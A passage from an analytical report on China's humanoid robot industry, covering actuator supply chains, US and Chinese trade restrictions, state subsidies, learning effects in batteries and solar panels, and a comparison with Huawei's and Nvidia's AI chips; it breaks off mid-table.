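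Much of the saving comes from the joints. Unitree uses quasi-direct drives, which Knuhtsen and colleagues say can be up to 80 percent cheaper than joints with strain-wave reducers. Many workshops can cut the drives' low-ratio planetary gears on standard machines, whereas making a strain-wave reducer takes about 13 steps. An American company could choose the same design and avoid some of the most expensive parts.

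Unitree chose gears that multiply the motor's force relatively little, so the motor has to draw more current, and the heat it produces rises with the square of the current. Early G1s could hold two kilograms with outstretched arms for only a few seconds before needing about half an hour to cool down. Unitree later reduced the wasted current and added a fan-cooled section around the pelvis. These changes are a better example of the benefits of repeated redesign than the robot's price, although Knuhtsen and colleagues had no durability test results.

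Chinese parts alone haven't made Optimus cheap either. Counterpoint Research estimates that the third version costs more than $60,000 to make in late 2026, and that its new hands account for nearly a fifth of the parts cost. That total is more than three times Elon Musk's target of $20,000. In an article by Sun for the South China Morning Post, Chinese robotics experts warned, perhaps rightly, that Tesla might be unable to reach the target without Chinese suppliers.

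### Who makes each part

China's position varies greatly from part to part. McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* gives each country's share of world production capacity for four actuator components. A dash means McKinsey includes the country in "rest of the world".

| Component | China | Japan | Germany | South Korea | US | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent magnets | 90% | 3% | – | – | 3% | 4% |
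| Precision bearings | 40% | 25% | 20% | – | – | 15% |
| Encoders and position sensors | 40% | 30% | 15% | – | – | 15% |
| Driver boards and power electronics | 30% | 20% | – | 15% | – | 35% |

An American robot maker that lost its Chinese suppliers could look for bearings in Japan or Germany, which together have more capacity than China. It would have far more trouble replacing magnets. Capacity shares don't show how good the parts are or whether a factory would accept a small order, so finding a replacement could still take time.

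China depends on foreign companies for other parts of the joint. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90 percent of special ball screws, according to MERICS. In a ball screw, steel balls roll between the screw and its nut, which reduces friction. Humanoid makers also want planetary roller screws, which use threaded rollers instead of balls and can carry heavier loads. McKinsey expects these to be among the hardest parts to obtain as production grows, because few companies make them and they have few substitutes.

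Japan's Nabtesco supplies nearly 60 percent of the gearboxes for medium and large industrial robots, according to SemiAnalysis. Nabtesco customises almost every order. Sony makes 58 percent of the image sensors in cameras, and German companies make most of the grippers and tools that fit on the end of a robot arm. Chinese robot makers also rely on Nvidia's computers. They can assemble most of a robot from local parts, but a Japanese or German export ban could stop production of their most precise machines.

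A part's origin can be hard to establish. SemiAnalysis explains that a company can process Chinese materials elsewhere and still label the finished component "Made in USA". A robot maker that switches to an American or Mexican supplier may therefore still depend on China two or three steps earlier in the supply chain, and China's share of that chain could be larger than trade figures show.

### Parts from cars, phones and drones

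McKinsey's assessment suggests that humanoid makers benefit most where another industry already buys similar parts in huge numbers.

| Carries over with small changes | Needs more adaptation | Has no large industry to borrow from |
|---|---|---|
| Battery cells, motors, power electronics, standard bearings, cameras and lidar | Encoders, balance sensors and computer vision hardware from self-driving cars | Strain-wave reducers, planetary roller screws, and force and touch sensors |

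Carmakers in China assembled 31.3 million vehicles in 2024, and 40.9 percent of them were electric or plug-in hybrid, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. That is about 12.8 million vehicles, each with at least one drive motor. If the roughly 16,000 humanoids sold in 2025 had 28 joint actuators each, as Optimus does, they needed about 450,000 motors. Sales to the car industry can cover the cost of a specialised magnet or winding machine, which the supplier can then also use for robots.

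The Chinese carmaker GAC uses batteries derived from electric cars in its GoMate robot, and its rival XPeng uses sensors and navigation software from self-driving cars in its robot, Iron. But car parts are often too large or use too much power for humanoids. McKinsey says vision hardware from self-driving cars needs considerable repackaging to fit in one.

The phone and drone industries helped China develop its supply of smaller robot parts. As phone production grew, the price of GPS equipment fell from $800 in 2003 to less than $14 in 2013, which helped make DJI's cheap drones possible. China now has more than 3,000 suppliers of drone parts. Many of them had learned to mass-produce small motors, drive circuits, encoders and batteries before makers of humanoid robots needed these parts.

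These industries mainly give Chinese robotics companies an advantage of scale, which is weakest for some of the parts that are hardest to make. According to McKinsey, even in China suppliers won't build factories for humanoid parts until orders grow, and orders can't grow much until the parts get cheaper. Fast prototyping may help Chinese companies find designs that use more car and drone parts, as Unitree did with its joints, but a foreign company can copy such a design once it is on sale.

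### China's magnet controls

Trade restrictions show how much companies depend on a supplier better than market shares do, because a restriction forces companies to look for a replacement. In April 2025, China began requiring licences to export several rare-earth metals and magnets that contain them. According to Tom's Hardware, Elon Musk complained that the restriction had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot, and Tesla had to apply for a licence.

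Tesla evidently had no immediate substitute for the magnets, but when Musk complained, he didn't say how many robots Tesla had failed to build or how long it had waited. Tesla still hadn't shown the third version of Optimus in public almost a year later, so magnets were probably not the only cause of its delays.

If Optimus production kept rising and falling with Chinese licensing decisions, that would be strong evidence that Tesla depends on Chinese magnets. If Tesla switched to other magnets within a year or two at little extra cost, that would suggest it had been buying from China mainly because of price. SemiAnalysis expects a switch to take longer. China refines 93 percent of the material for these magnets, and a new producer needs five to ten years to reach high volume.

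Neither result would be much evidence about the role of fast prototyping. Magnets are small and keep for years, so a company in California can store enough for many prototypes. China's advantage in magnets comes from refining and processing on a huge scale, and it would remain even if Shenzhen's robot makers moved abroad.

Tesla's suppliers may provide a better test of whether location matters. Counterpoint Research reports that they are expanding in China and abroad to meet Tesla's plan for 20,000 robots a week, more than all companies worldwide shipped in the first half of 2026. If the same Chinese companies can make joints as cheaply abroad, their experience matters more than being near other Chinese suppliers.

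### Drones without Chinese parts

Bethel, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* that the US has been trying to build more of its own drones since 2020 and hasn't finished. They warn that fire services and other public agencies could lose access to affordable drones before American replacements exist.

The restrictions became much broader on December 22, 2025, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2025), the US communications regulator, added foreign drones and their critical components to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk. New models of listed equipment can't get the FCC approval that most electronic devices need before companies can import or sell them. The rule applies to products from every foreign country, not just China, although the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security can grant exemptions,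 according to the legal news site Mondaq.

Americans could keep using the drones they owned, and companies could keep selling models that already had approval. The FCC has since proposed ending imports of already approved models that count as "military-grade", according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The slow progress since 2020 supports the claim that a lost supply chain is hard to rebuild. But for most of that time, private buyers could still choose a cheaper Chinese drone, so American manufacturers had little reason to expand. The coming years will be a fairer test because new foreign models no longer compete. High prices despite strong demand would be evidence that a dense supply chain is essential, while American drones that matched DJI's 2025 models on price and performance within a few years would be evidence against it.

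Even if prices were high, researchers couldn't tell whether a lack of scale or slow build cycles had hurt American companies unless they also knew how often the companies changed their designs before and after losing foreign parts. The rule's effects could also make China seem more important than it is, because companies lose access to new Japanese and Taiwanese components as well.

### The American ban on new foreign robots

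On July 28, 2026, the FCC (2026) extended the Covered List to "advanced robotic devices" from any foreign country. According to the law firm Fenwick, the category includes humanoids, four-legged robots and other mobile robots that can find their way around. It doesn't cover traditional fixed robot arms, which make up most of the market.

The ban applies only to new models. Companies can keep importing robots that the FCC had already approved, owners can keep using them, and the federal government can buy any robot. A maker can apply to the Department of War for conditional approval.

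This design makes the ban an unusually direct test of the argument about speed. According to the testing company Nemko, changing a "logic-bearing" component in an approved robot makes it a new model, which loses the exemption. A temporary waiver allows routine software updates until January 1, 2029. Unitree can therefore keep selling its approved robots in the US, but it can't freely replace their electronics or bring in new generations.

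If frequent redesign is Unitree's main advantage, the models it sells in the United States should soon fall behind those it sells elsewhere, and American competitors should start to win its customers. If low prices matter more, the old models could keep selling for years. Some Americans may keep buying an old Unitree robot only because they lack an affordable alternative, so researchers would have to compare American sales with those in a country that allows the new models.

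The ban came into force only a few months ago, so there is little evidence of its effects. It is also a weaker test of dependence on Chinese parts than the drone rule, which covers critical components as well as complete drones. The FCC's summary of the robot rule lists only complete robots, and Bethel and colleagues say it isn't clear how the regulator will treat robots assembled in the US with foreign parts. If American companies can still import Chinese joints, the ban could help them grow while they continue to depend on Chinese suppliers.

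### Unitree robots in American laboratories

University researchers could feel the ban early because they buy so many of Unitree's machines. Bethel and colleagues report that 74 percent of Unitree's humanoids go to universities, research institutions and individual developers, and only 9 percent to industrial users. Unitree sold 5,500 humanoids in 2025, so those shares would be about 4,100 for researchers and developers and 500 for industry. These figures are worldwide, so they don't show how many American laboratories rely on Unitree. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Nvidia, Apple and Meta have each bought hundreds of G1s.

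Price is the main reason. Unitree's cheapest four-legged robot now costs less than $2,000, while Boston Dynamics' Spot, a more capable machine, launched at $74,500 in 2020. For research on how robots learn or work in groups, several cheap robots can be more useful than a single better one.

American-made robots would still depend on foreign suppliers. Bethel and colleagues say that nobody currently winds the motors for humanoid actuators in the US, and that even parts designed there usually have to be manufactured abroad. They also describe how a foreign company turned four-legged robot research funded by the US Army Research Laboratory into a product. The American version now costs about 60 times as much as the foreign one.

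Laboratories can keep their existing robots and buy previously approved models, but the rule has no exemption for academic research. Bethel and colleagues propose letting qualified institutions import small numbers of new robots if they keep them off outside networks and don't resell them. They also recommend more federal money for robotics research, which would benefit researchers like them. Their evidence on prices is stronger than their comparison of the two countries' robot densities, which uses the outdated figure of 322 for China.

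The ban could harm American research without helping American manufacturers. If laboratories publish less or move to simulation because they can't get new robots, that would show how much they depended on cheap Chinese hardware. If they switch to American robots at similar prices within a few years, that would show Unitree was easier to replace in this market than it looks today.

### China's export licences for robots

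China is due to start requiring export licences for legged robots, joints, hands and software on December 29, 2026. Because the licences cover joints and hands, they could affect American robot makers that the FCC's ban protects from competition. They could also make it harder for laboratories to get Unitree robots that the FCC still allows.

If Chinese officials grant licences for nearly every order within days, the rule will provide very little evidence about how much companies such as Tesla depend on Chinese parts. Long delays or refusals would force these companies to use up their stocks and then find other suppliers. If a company then kept building and improving its robots with joints from Japan, Germany or its own factory, that would be strong evidence that a Chinese supply chain is not necessary.

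An American humanoid maker that lost its Chinese suppliers might pay twice as much for each joint but still finish a new prototype every month. It would then have depended on China for cheap parts, not for fast development. If its prototypes also took much longer, the new suppliers might still be learning the work. Only a delay that continued after they were experienced would point to distance as the cause.

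## State support, home demand and production experience

Trade restrictions may eventually show how much foreign robot makers need Chinese suppliers, but they won't explain why China has so many. The state could have funded these suppliers, Chinese factories could have kept them in business by buying robots, or the suppliers could have learned to make cheap parts through years of production in other industries. The more these factors account for China's lead, the smaller the role of fast prototyping.

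### A decade of robot policy

Since at least 2014, President Xi Jinping has called for China to prioritize robotics. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, named robotics one of ten strategic technologies and gave local officials incentives to support Chinese manufacturers. A five-year plan for robotics followed in 2021, and in 2023 China issued a "Robot+" plan to spread robots through the economy. Grant-Chapman and colleagues report that the industry met or exceeded most of the targets for 2025.

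One of China's goals was to have two or three of the world's leading humanoid companies by 2025. The USCC's *Humanoid Robots* (2024) expressed doubt that China could meet its goals on time and described many of them as vague. But in 2025, AgiBot and Unitree each sold more than ten times as many humanoids as the leading American companies combined. Still, meeting a target is weak evidence that the plan caused the growth, because planners can choose industries that are already growing.

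The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, makes AI-driven robots a priority for the whole economy. According to IFR, thousands of regional and industry plans must align with it. MERICS reports that a related plan aims to double the robot density of Chinese manufacturing by 2030.

In June 2026, the industry ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies began a drive to put humanoid robots to work. Ten provinces must each find at least 20 uses for them, and participating state-owned companies at least ten each, according to Trivium China's *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (2026). Tian reports in *China fast tracks humanoid robots and embodied AI into industry* that officials had until the end of June to submit plans and until the end of November to report progress.

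Both articles give the goal as 10,000 robots deployed by the end of the year. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, the notice sets a goal of having the "capacity" to deploy that many, so officials could declare success with fewer at work. A sample entry in the official planning form describes ten robots plugging high-voltage test connectors into battery packs, each in 15 seconds or less and with a success rate of at least 99 percent. If all 200 provincial sites were that size, they would need only 2,000 robots, and state-owned companies would have to find uses for the other 8,000.

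In *The Deployment Gap*, a Wilson Center commentary, Cheung sees the drive as a change of method, because the state is now organising demand as well as funding supply. The industry ministry says that training robots in real workplaces will cut the cost of trial and error and let companies improve their products faster.

### What the large sums count

The most quoted figure for state support is Reuters' estimate of more than $20 billion. Grant-Chapman and colleagues describe it as subsidies for robot companies from late 2024 to early 2025, a total that includes tax breaks, loans and investments by state-backed funds as well as grants. Cheung describes it as money for humanoids and related technologies. Governments had allocated the money but had not necessarily spent it. Companies also have to repay loans, and a fund that buys shares may later sell them at a profit, so the cost to taxpayers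 could be much lower than $20 billion.

The largest national sum is 1 trillion yuan, or about $137 billion, which a state venture capital fund and three regional funds aim to invest over 20 years. That averages 50 billion yuan a year, about $7 billion, and robot companies must share it with AI and other new industries.

Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen, promised to spend $150 billion on industrial robots and innovation centres, according to VoxChina's *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?*. That is more than three times the estimated $47 billion size of China's entire robotics market in 2024, so the promise probably covered many years or a lot of other factory equipment.

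Completed purchases are a better guide to what governments have spent. Reuters reporters reviewed nearly 1,000 fulfilled public tenders for the investigation in SigmaLive's *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job*.

| Sum | What it counts | Whether governments have spent it |
|---|---|---|
| Over $20 billion | Grants, loans, tax credits and investment, late 2024 to early 2025 | Allocated; amount spent unclear |
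| 1 trillion yuan ($137 billion) | Investment in AI, robotics and other new industries over 20 years | Mostly still to come |
| $150 billion | Guangdong's plans for robots and innovation centres | Promised; amount spent unclear |
| 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) each | Robotics funds in Beijing and Guangzhou | Launched; amount spent unclear |
| $230 million | Public purchases of humanoids and related items, first half of 2026 | Yes |

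Public purchases rose from $6 million in the first half of 2024 to $62 million in the first half of 2025, but even the 2026 figure is about 1 percent of the $20 billion.

### How the money reaches companies

Purchase subsidies are the simplest form of support. Guangzhou began paying 20 percent of the price of robots from local manufacturers in 2014, and Tianjin introduced discounts for first-time buyers of locally made robots in 2018. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Robotics Pioneers Pivot to Embodied AI as First-Half Revenues Surge* (2026), Jiangsu province now gives consumers 15 percent off humanoids and robot dogs, up to 1,500 yuan. That maximum is less than 4 percent of the price of Unitree's $5,900 humanoid (about 40,000 yuan).

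A 20 percent subsidy can make a difference to a factory that is close to buying a humanoid. Guotai Securities puts the highest price at which a humanoid pays for itself in two years at 160,000 yuan, and the subsidy would raise that to 200,000 yuan. Most industrial humanoids would still be too expensive.

Other programmes pay for development. Shanghai's Minhang district refunds up to 30 percent of what a company spends developing joints, sensors and other core parts, to a maximum of 30 million yuan ($4.5 million), if the product reaches the market. Beijing offers first-use awards of up to 500,000 yuan for a new robot's first trial with a customer. The award can cover materials and machining for several versions built during the trial, and the research between versions.

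Beijing's city government is therefore paying directly for repeated prototype builds. A startup there might rebuild its robot often because parts arrive quickly, because the city covers some of the cost, or both. Company accounts of fast prototyping rarely mention the city's funding.

Some districts also provide premises. Beijing's E-Town technology zone offers robot companies free workspace, help with computing costs and vouchers for buying training data. Lingyi iTech, a parts supplier, went from planning a robot factory there to starting production in four months, which its vice-president credited to the city's support. The factory's initial target is 10,000 robots a year.

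Shared data centres are meant to save each company from collecting its own recordings. The regional government of Guangxi paid UBTech $18 million to equip the centre in Liuzhou. A novice trainer there might need 300 attempts to record one usable movement, and an experienced trainer 50. Staff told Reuters that the centre had no clear path to profit.

State-backed companies are also customers. China Mobile bought $17 million of humanoids from Unitree, AgiBot and others in 2025, and also invests in Unitree. At least four of the five largest humanoid makers have state-linked investors, according to ChinaTechNews' *China tech war expands to humanoid robots* (2026).

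Investment is replacing some older subsidies. Tech Buzz China reports that new rules against wasteful competition make it harder for cities to attract companies with cheap land and tax rebates, so more cities now buy shares in them. Officials who invest public money are expected not to lose it, and they push companies to find customers early. This pressure, which is unrelated to how quickly parts arrive, could be one reason Chinese robots reach the market sooner than American ones.

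### Who buys humanoids

Chinese companies shipped about 18,500 humanoids in the first half of 2026. No source fully breaks down sales by type of customer, but two rough calculations suggest how many went to the state.

- From spending: $230 million ÷ $46,000, Morgan Stanley's average price for 2025 = 5,000 robots, or 27 percent
- From training centres: 13,000 robots × four-fifths with state backing = 10,400 robots, or 56 percent

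The first figure could be too high because it assumes that all the money bought robots, although some paid for training systems and other equipment. It could also be too low if prices have fallen or if state-owned companies bought robots outside these tenders. The second is closer to a maximum, because The Economist said training centres received "up to" 70 percent of the humanoids made. The state's share was probably between a quarter and a half.

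Laboratories are another large group of customers, and together with individual developers they buy most of Unitree's humanoids. Some of this demand also comes from the state, since many Chinese universities are public.

UBTech depends much more on state-owned companies. In the last quarter of 2025 it won contracts from them worth at least $123 million, slightly more than its humanoid revenue for the whole year. Chinese humanoid orders totalled more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million) in 2025, and many came from state-owned companies, according to Morgan Stanley figures in Chan (2026), *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*. These companies wanted the robots for power plants, data centres and entertainment.

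Shows and events are a smaller market that may already be filling up. Ai Lin, a livestreamer in Hangzhou, paid $30,000 for a humanoid and rents it out for about $440 a day, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese robots have captivated the world* (2026). "They're basically oversized toys," Ai said. A rental company told Reuters that the daily price of a dancing robot had fallen from about $1,500 in 2025 to between $440 and $600. Before staff and transport costs, Ai would need about 68 days of rentals at $440 to recover the purchase price, compared with about 20 days at the 2025 price.

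Some private demand is for robots that do useful work. Galbot's wheeled robots fetch medicines in pharmacies in more than two dozen Chinese cities. Each item takes about a minute, and Galbot says that more than 95 percent of attempts succeed. Such uses are still rare, so the state, laboratories and entertainment businesses probably buy most Chinese humanoids.

### Why factories buy industrial robots

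Ordinary factories buy industrial robots for different reasons. In 2019, Cheng, Jia and colleagues used a survey of manufacturers and administrative data to relate the spread of these robots to labour costs and government policy. *Rise of the Robots in China*, a summary from SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford, gives the main causes as a labour shortage, rising wages and the wish to keep the whole industrial chain in China.

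The study can't show how many robots wages and subsidies each account for, because the two rose together. Comparing subsidised companies with others wouldn't isolate the effect of subsidies either. Cheng and colleagues found that innovation subsidies went disproportionately to state-owned and politically connected companies, which may also find it easier to borrow money for robots.

A newer study described by the Philadelphia Fed treats purchase subsidies as a discount on robot prices. It cites a rise in China's robot density from 25 in 2013 to 187 in 2019, the period when Made in China 2025 expanded such subsidies. Density did grow, though both figures probably rely on the old, incomplete count of workers.

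Foreign brands sell many robots in China even though subsidies such as Guangzhou's favour local manufacturers, which suggests that factories have strong reasons of their own to buy robots. China and the US also add robots per worker at similar rates, which points to the size of China's manufacturing sector as the main source of demand.

### Practice in making batteries

The best measurement of what production experience contributes comes from electric-car batteries, which share a supply chain with humanoids. In *Drive Down the Cost*, Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025) studied sales in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020. Battery makers keep their costs secret, so the economists inferred the cost of each battery from car prices. They estimated how strongly buyers react to price, used this to infer the companies' profit margins, and subtracted those margins from the prices.

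Barwick and colleagues also had to deal with reverse causation. An efficient company sells more batteries and so gains more experience, which can make experience look like the cause of its low costs. They therefore used differences in experience that came from government policy. A supplier gained extra sales if its batteries went into cars sold in countries with generous subsidies, however efficient it was. From 2016 to 2019, China also limited its subsidies to cars with batteries from an approved list of domestic makers, which raised those makers' sales further.

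SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies* summarises the same research with somewhat different estimates.

| Finding | January 2025 paper | SCCEI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost each time a maker's total output doubles | 7.5% | 9.2% |
| Share of the fall in battery costs due to this learning | 35.5% | 42% |
| Share due to industry-wide technical progress | 39.9% | 34% |
| Extra electric-car sales from subsidies alone | 29.9% | 27.9% |
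| Extra sales from subsidies and learning together | 170% | 204% |

Both learning rates are less than half the 20 percent that is typical of Wright's law. The simple law credits experience with everything that happens as output grows, whereas Barwick and colleagues separated out larger factories, cheaper materials and general technical progress. Unitree sold 5,500 humanoids in 2025, about 37 times as many as a leading American company, which is 5.2 doublings. Its cost compared with the American company's would be:

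- At 20 percent: 0.8^5.2 ≈ 31 percent
- At 9.2 percent: 0.908^5.2 ≈ 61 percent
- At 7.5 percent: 0.925^5.2 ≈ 67 percent

Practice alone would make Unitree's robots about a third cheaper. That is a large advantage, but much smaller than the simple law implies. Larger factories could increase it. Robots may also have a different learning rate from battery cells, because making cells depends more on machines than assembling robots does.

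The battery study doesn't fully separate scale from speed either. A battery line has hundreds of settings, and engineers learn by adjusting them. Tesla and Panasonic's factory in Nevada initially scrapped 80 to 90 percent of its output and took years to cut that to 15 percent. Making more batteries gave its engineers more chances to try changes, though on the production line rather than in a prototype workshop.

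Know-how also spread less between battery makers than between memory chip makers. A battery maker learned only about 4 percent as much from a battery made by another company as from one of its own, and even that effect was statistically uncertain. But small makers still got 56 percent of their learning from other companies because they had so little production experience themselves, while the largest learned mainly from their own production. If robots are similar, a small humanoid maker could learn more from its rivals' combined output than from its own.

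### City subsidies and solar panels

*Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) examines whether subsidies can build a local industry, using the case of solar panels in Chinese cities from 2004 to 2020. It compares each city that introduced solar subsidies with a weighted mix of other cities that had followed a similar path beforehand, and measures how far the two diverged afterwards.

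Subsidies for production and innovation worked better than subsidies for buying panels. An earlier version of the study found that production subsidies caused large increases in output, innovation and productivity. A city that pays residents to install panels may enrich factories elsewhere, which probably explains part of the difference. Guangzhou's robot subsidy avoids this problem by covering only local manufacturers.

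A city can gain at another's expense if companies move between them or take each other's customers. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues used a model of the whole country to account for this and estimate that the policies' local effects explain 40 to 50 percent of the national changes in solar innovation, prices and revenue. Benefits to Chinese citizens exceeded the cost of the subsidies by 65 percent, and innovation subsidies gave the best value.

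City subsidies were therefore a major cause of China's success in solar panels, but at least half of the change had other causes. Solar panels are also much more standardized than humanoid robots, so manufacturers could keep gaining experience with nearly the same design.

Subsidies encouraged invention in the car industry too. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policies and Innovation*, found that raising a company's financial incentives for electric vehicles by 10 percent increased its electric-vehicle innovation by about 4 percent. If the relationship holds for larger changes, doubling the incentives would increase innovation by about 32 percent (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32). More inventions don't necessarily mean shorter build cycles, since the company could have hired more engineers.

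### National strategy or a large manufacturing sector

Grant-Chapman and colleagues at CSIS call policy "crucial" but say commercial causes are arguably more important. They emphasise nearby suppliers, the huge home market, companies that make their own parts, AI research and data. Foreign robot companies manufacturing in China set up many of the supply chains that Chinese companies later used.

IFR and Jeff Burnstein of A3 put more weight on national strategy. But according to Zhang, Burnstein also told reporters that China's manufacturing strength and supply of parts were a major advantage. Fortune (2025) reports that McKinsey partner Ani Kelkar credits government incentives only "in part". These views therefore differ in emphasis. A3's members could benefit if Washington concluded that it needed a strategy too.

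CSIS makes the stronger argument about industrial robots, and IFR and A3 do so about humanoids. Companies have a commercial reason to buy industrial robots, foreign brands sell in large numbers, and China's factories would need many robots under almost any policy. Few humanoids, however, can yet earn back their price in a factory, and the market for them would be much smaller without public buyers and training centres.

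Unitree is a partial exception. It made a profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Its sales of cheap robots to laboratories around the world suggest a humanoid maker can succeed without depending mainly on Chinese state buyers. By contrast, subsidies made up about 42 percent of the 2025 profit of Deep Robotics, a Hangzhou company that mostly makes four-legged and wheeled robots.

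The commercial advantages that CSIS describes also result partly from earlier policy. China subsidised buyers of electric cars from 2010 to 2022, which increased sales of batteries, motors and sensors. The makers of these parts cut their costs as they gained production experience, and could then supply companies building humanoid robots. A robot startup founded after the subsidies ended may still benefit from them when it buys motors from a nearby supplier.

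Existing industry also shapes state support. Liuzhou can attract humanoid companies because it already has car factories to offer as test sites, and the same money would achieve less in a city with no manufacturing. A new cluster also gives local officials a reason to spend more to protect it. Because policy, demand and suppliers affect one another, adding up separate percentages for each would be misleading. In the battery study, subsidies and learning together raised sales by 60 to 70 percent more than the sum of their separate effects.

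Whether such a policy helps depends partly on when it starts. Barwick and colleagues estimate that China's approved list of battery makers would have left the country worse off if it had been introduced in 2021 instead of 2016, because manufacturers had less left to learn by then. Humanoid makers still have a great deal to learn, but some of what they learn now will be useless if the design changes.

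### About 150 makers and a price war

China had more than 140 humanoid robot makers and 330 models in 2025, according to its industry ministry. AgiBot and Unitree accounted for about 10,700 of the roughly 16,000 humanoids sold worldwide that year. Even if China's other makers had sold all the remaining robots, they would have averaged fewer than 40 each.

Most of these 140 companies have almost no advantage of scale. Together they try many designs, which fits the argument for fast prototyping better, but they learn less if they make similar mistakes instead of sharing their results. China's battery policy, by contrast, concentrated sales in a few approved companies so that they gained experience quickly.

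In November 2025 China's planning agency warned that companies were crowding into humanoids before the technology and business models were ready. One of its officials said this could lead to overcapacity and leave less money for research. The Chinese term for such competition is involution, in which prices and profits collapse without much gain in quality. The price of Leju's full-size humanoid fell 26 percent in 2025, to about $46,000, and Morgan Stanley expects the average price of a humanoid to fall 15 percent in 2026. Some of that reflects lower costs, so falling prices alone don't prove that companies are selling at a loss.

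Support tied to sales also gives buyers and sellers a reason to inflate sales figures. Sales between related parties are especially hard to judge. Liuzhou's government has invested in UBTech and also paid for a training centre that uses its robots, an arrangement Tech Buzz China calls "round-tripping". The robots are real, but the sale is weak evidence of whether an independent customer would want them. Beijing's first-use awards exclude sales in which either company owns more than 20 percent of the other, so officials there evidently see the risk.

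Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Reuters that waste is part of how this system reveals which companies can compete. In other industries, the same system has held down prices for years, ruined most competitors and left a few strong Chinese companies. Cheap products can outlast the companies that failed, and VoxChina's *Ray of Hope?* describes affordable panels as the most tangible legacy of China's solar policy.

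Many founders and investors expect Chinese humanoid makers to start closing or merging in late 2026 or 2027, as officials cut subsidies and focus on the strongest companies. Their suppliers are more likely to survive, since many also sell to car, phone and drone makers. Foreign robot companies could then have fewer Chinese competitors and still find their cheapest joints in Shenzhen.

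## AI chips and other AI hardware compared with robots

China's government has backed chips at least as strongly as robots. Its national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) for its third phase in 2024, more than twice Reuters' estimate of recent state support for robots. Chinese internet companies also want more AI chips than their suppliers can deliver. Yet China's best AI accelerators are several years behind Nvidia's, so public money and domestic demand alone don't explain its lead in robots.

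### Huawei against Nvidia

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI accelerators, which it sells under the name Ascend. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for 2026. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second, and the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, serves as a common unit.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators made in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, with 4-bit numbers | 2 petaflops (Ascend 950) | 13.5 petaflops (B300) |
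| Price of that chip | about $20,000 | about $40,000 |
| Total output, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip has almost seven times the computing power, so its chips' total computing power is about 26 times that of Huawei's. Per dollar, Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much computing power. The two companies may be level on memory bandwidth per dollar, and bandwidth often matters more than computing power when a chip is running a trained AI model. Huawei hasn't published a price, so these per-dollar comparisons use Epoch AI's assumption of $20,000 per Huawei chip.

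Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* rates Huawei's Ascend 950 between Nvidia's H100 and the newer H200, while Epoch AI puts it at about half an H100. Much of the disagreement may come from the number format used to compare the chips. The Ascend reaches 1 petaflop with 8-bit numbers, compared with about 2 for the H100. It reaches 2 petaflops only with less precise 4-bit numbers, which the H100 can't process directly.

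Huawei's software is another weakness. The AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Its next major model, V4, came out in April 2026 with software already adapted to Ascend. This is progress, though running a finished model is easier than training one.

ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei expects $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and that its chairman, Eric Xu, says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen from 66 percent in 2024 to about zero because of U.S. and Chinese restrictions, so Huawei's sales there are poor evidence that its chips are as good as Nvidia's.

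Huawei's main difficulty is getting its chips made. It does not seem slow at designing them. It plans a new Ascend generation every year, and in September 2026 it brought the training version of its next chip forward by three quarters while admitting that it couldn't meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

### The shortage of memory

An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and exchanges data with it through thousands of tiny wires. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron lead the market. Before the United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 production by where the memory comes from:

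- Slower memory of a more ordinary type, probably Chinese: 750,000 chips
- Stockpiled HBM, or HBM smuggled in 2025: 430,000
- Chinese-made HBM: 240,000
- HBM smuggled in 2026: 80,000

Only 16 percent of the chips use Chinese-made HBM. The smuggling figures are speculative because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis expects it to start 100,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once. But Nvidia is also getting more computing out of each gigabyte of memory, so a 20-fold expansion closes only part of the gap. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's lead in total output would be:

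- 2026: 73 times the usable memory × 2.7 times the computing per gigabyte ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 times the usable memory × 9 times the computing per gigabyte ≈ 100

### Why chips are slow to revise

Engineers send a finished chip design to the factory in a step called tape-out. The factory turns the design into masks, plates that each carry part of the pattern for one layer. For each of dozens of layers, it coats the wafer, shines light through a mask, etches the pattern and adds material. A full set of masks for an advanced chip costs millions of dollars. If a test reveals a fault, the company may have to pay for new masks and start again.

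JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip made by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, takes about eight months from the first step on the wafer to the finished package, according to Tom's Hardware. A similar chip from Taiwan's TSMC takes about three months. The table compares these times with some that companies report for other hardware.

| What the engineers wait for | Reported time |
|---|---|
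| Change to one humanoid component, Shenzhen | 2 hours |
| Simple machined part, United States | 1 day |
| Robot prototype, Shenzhen | A few days |
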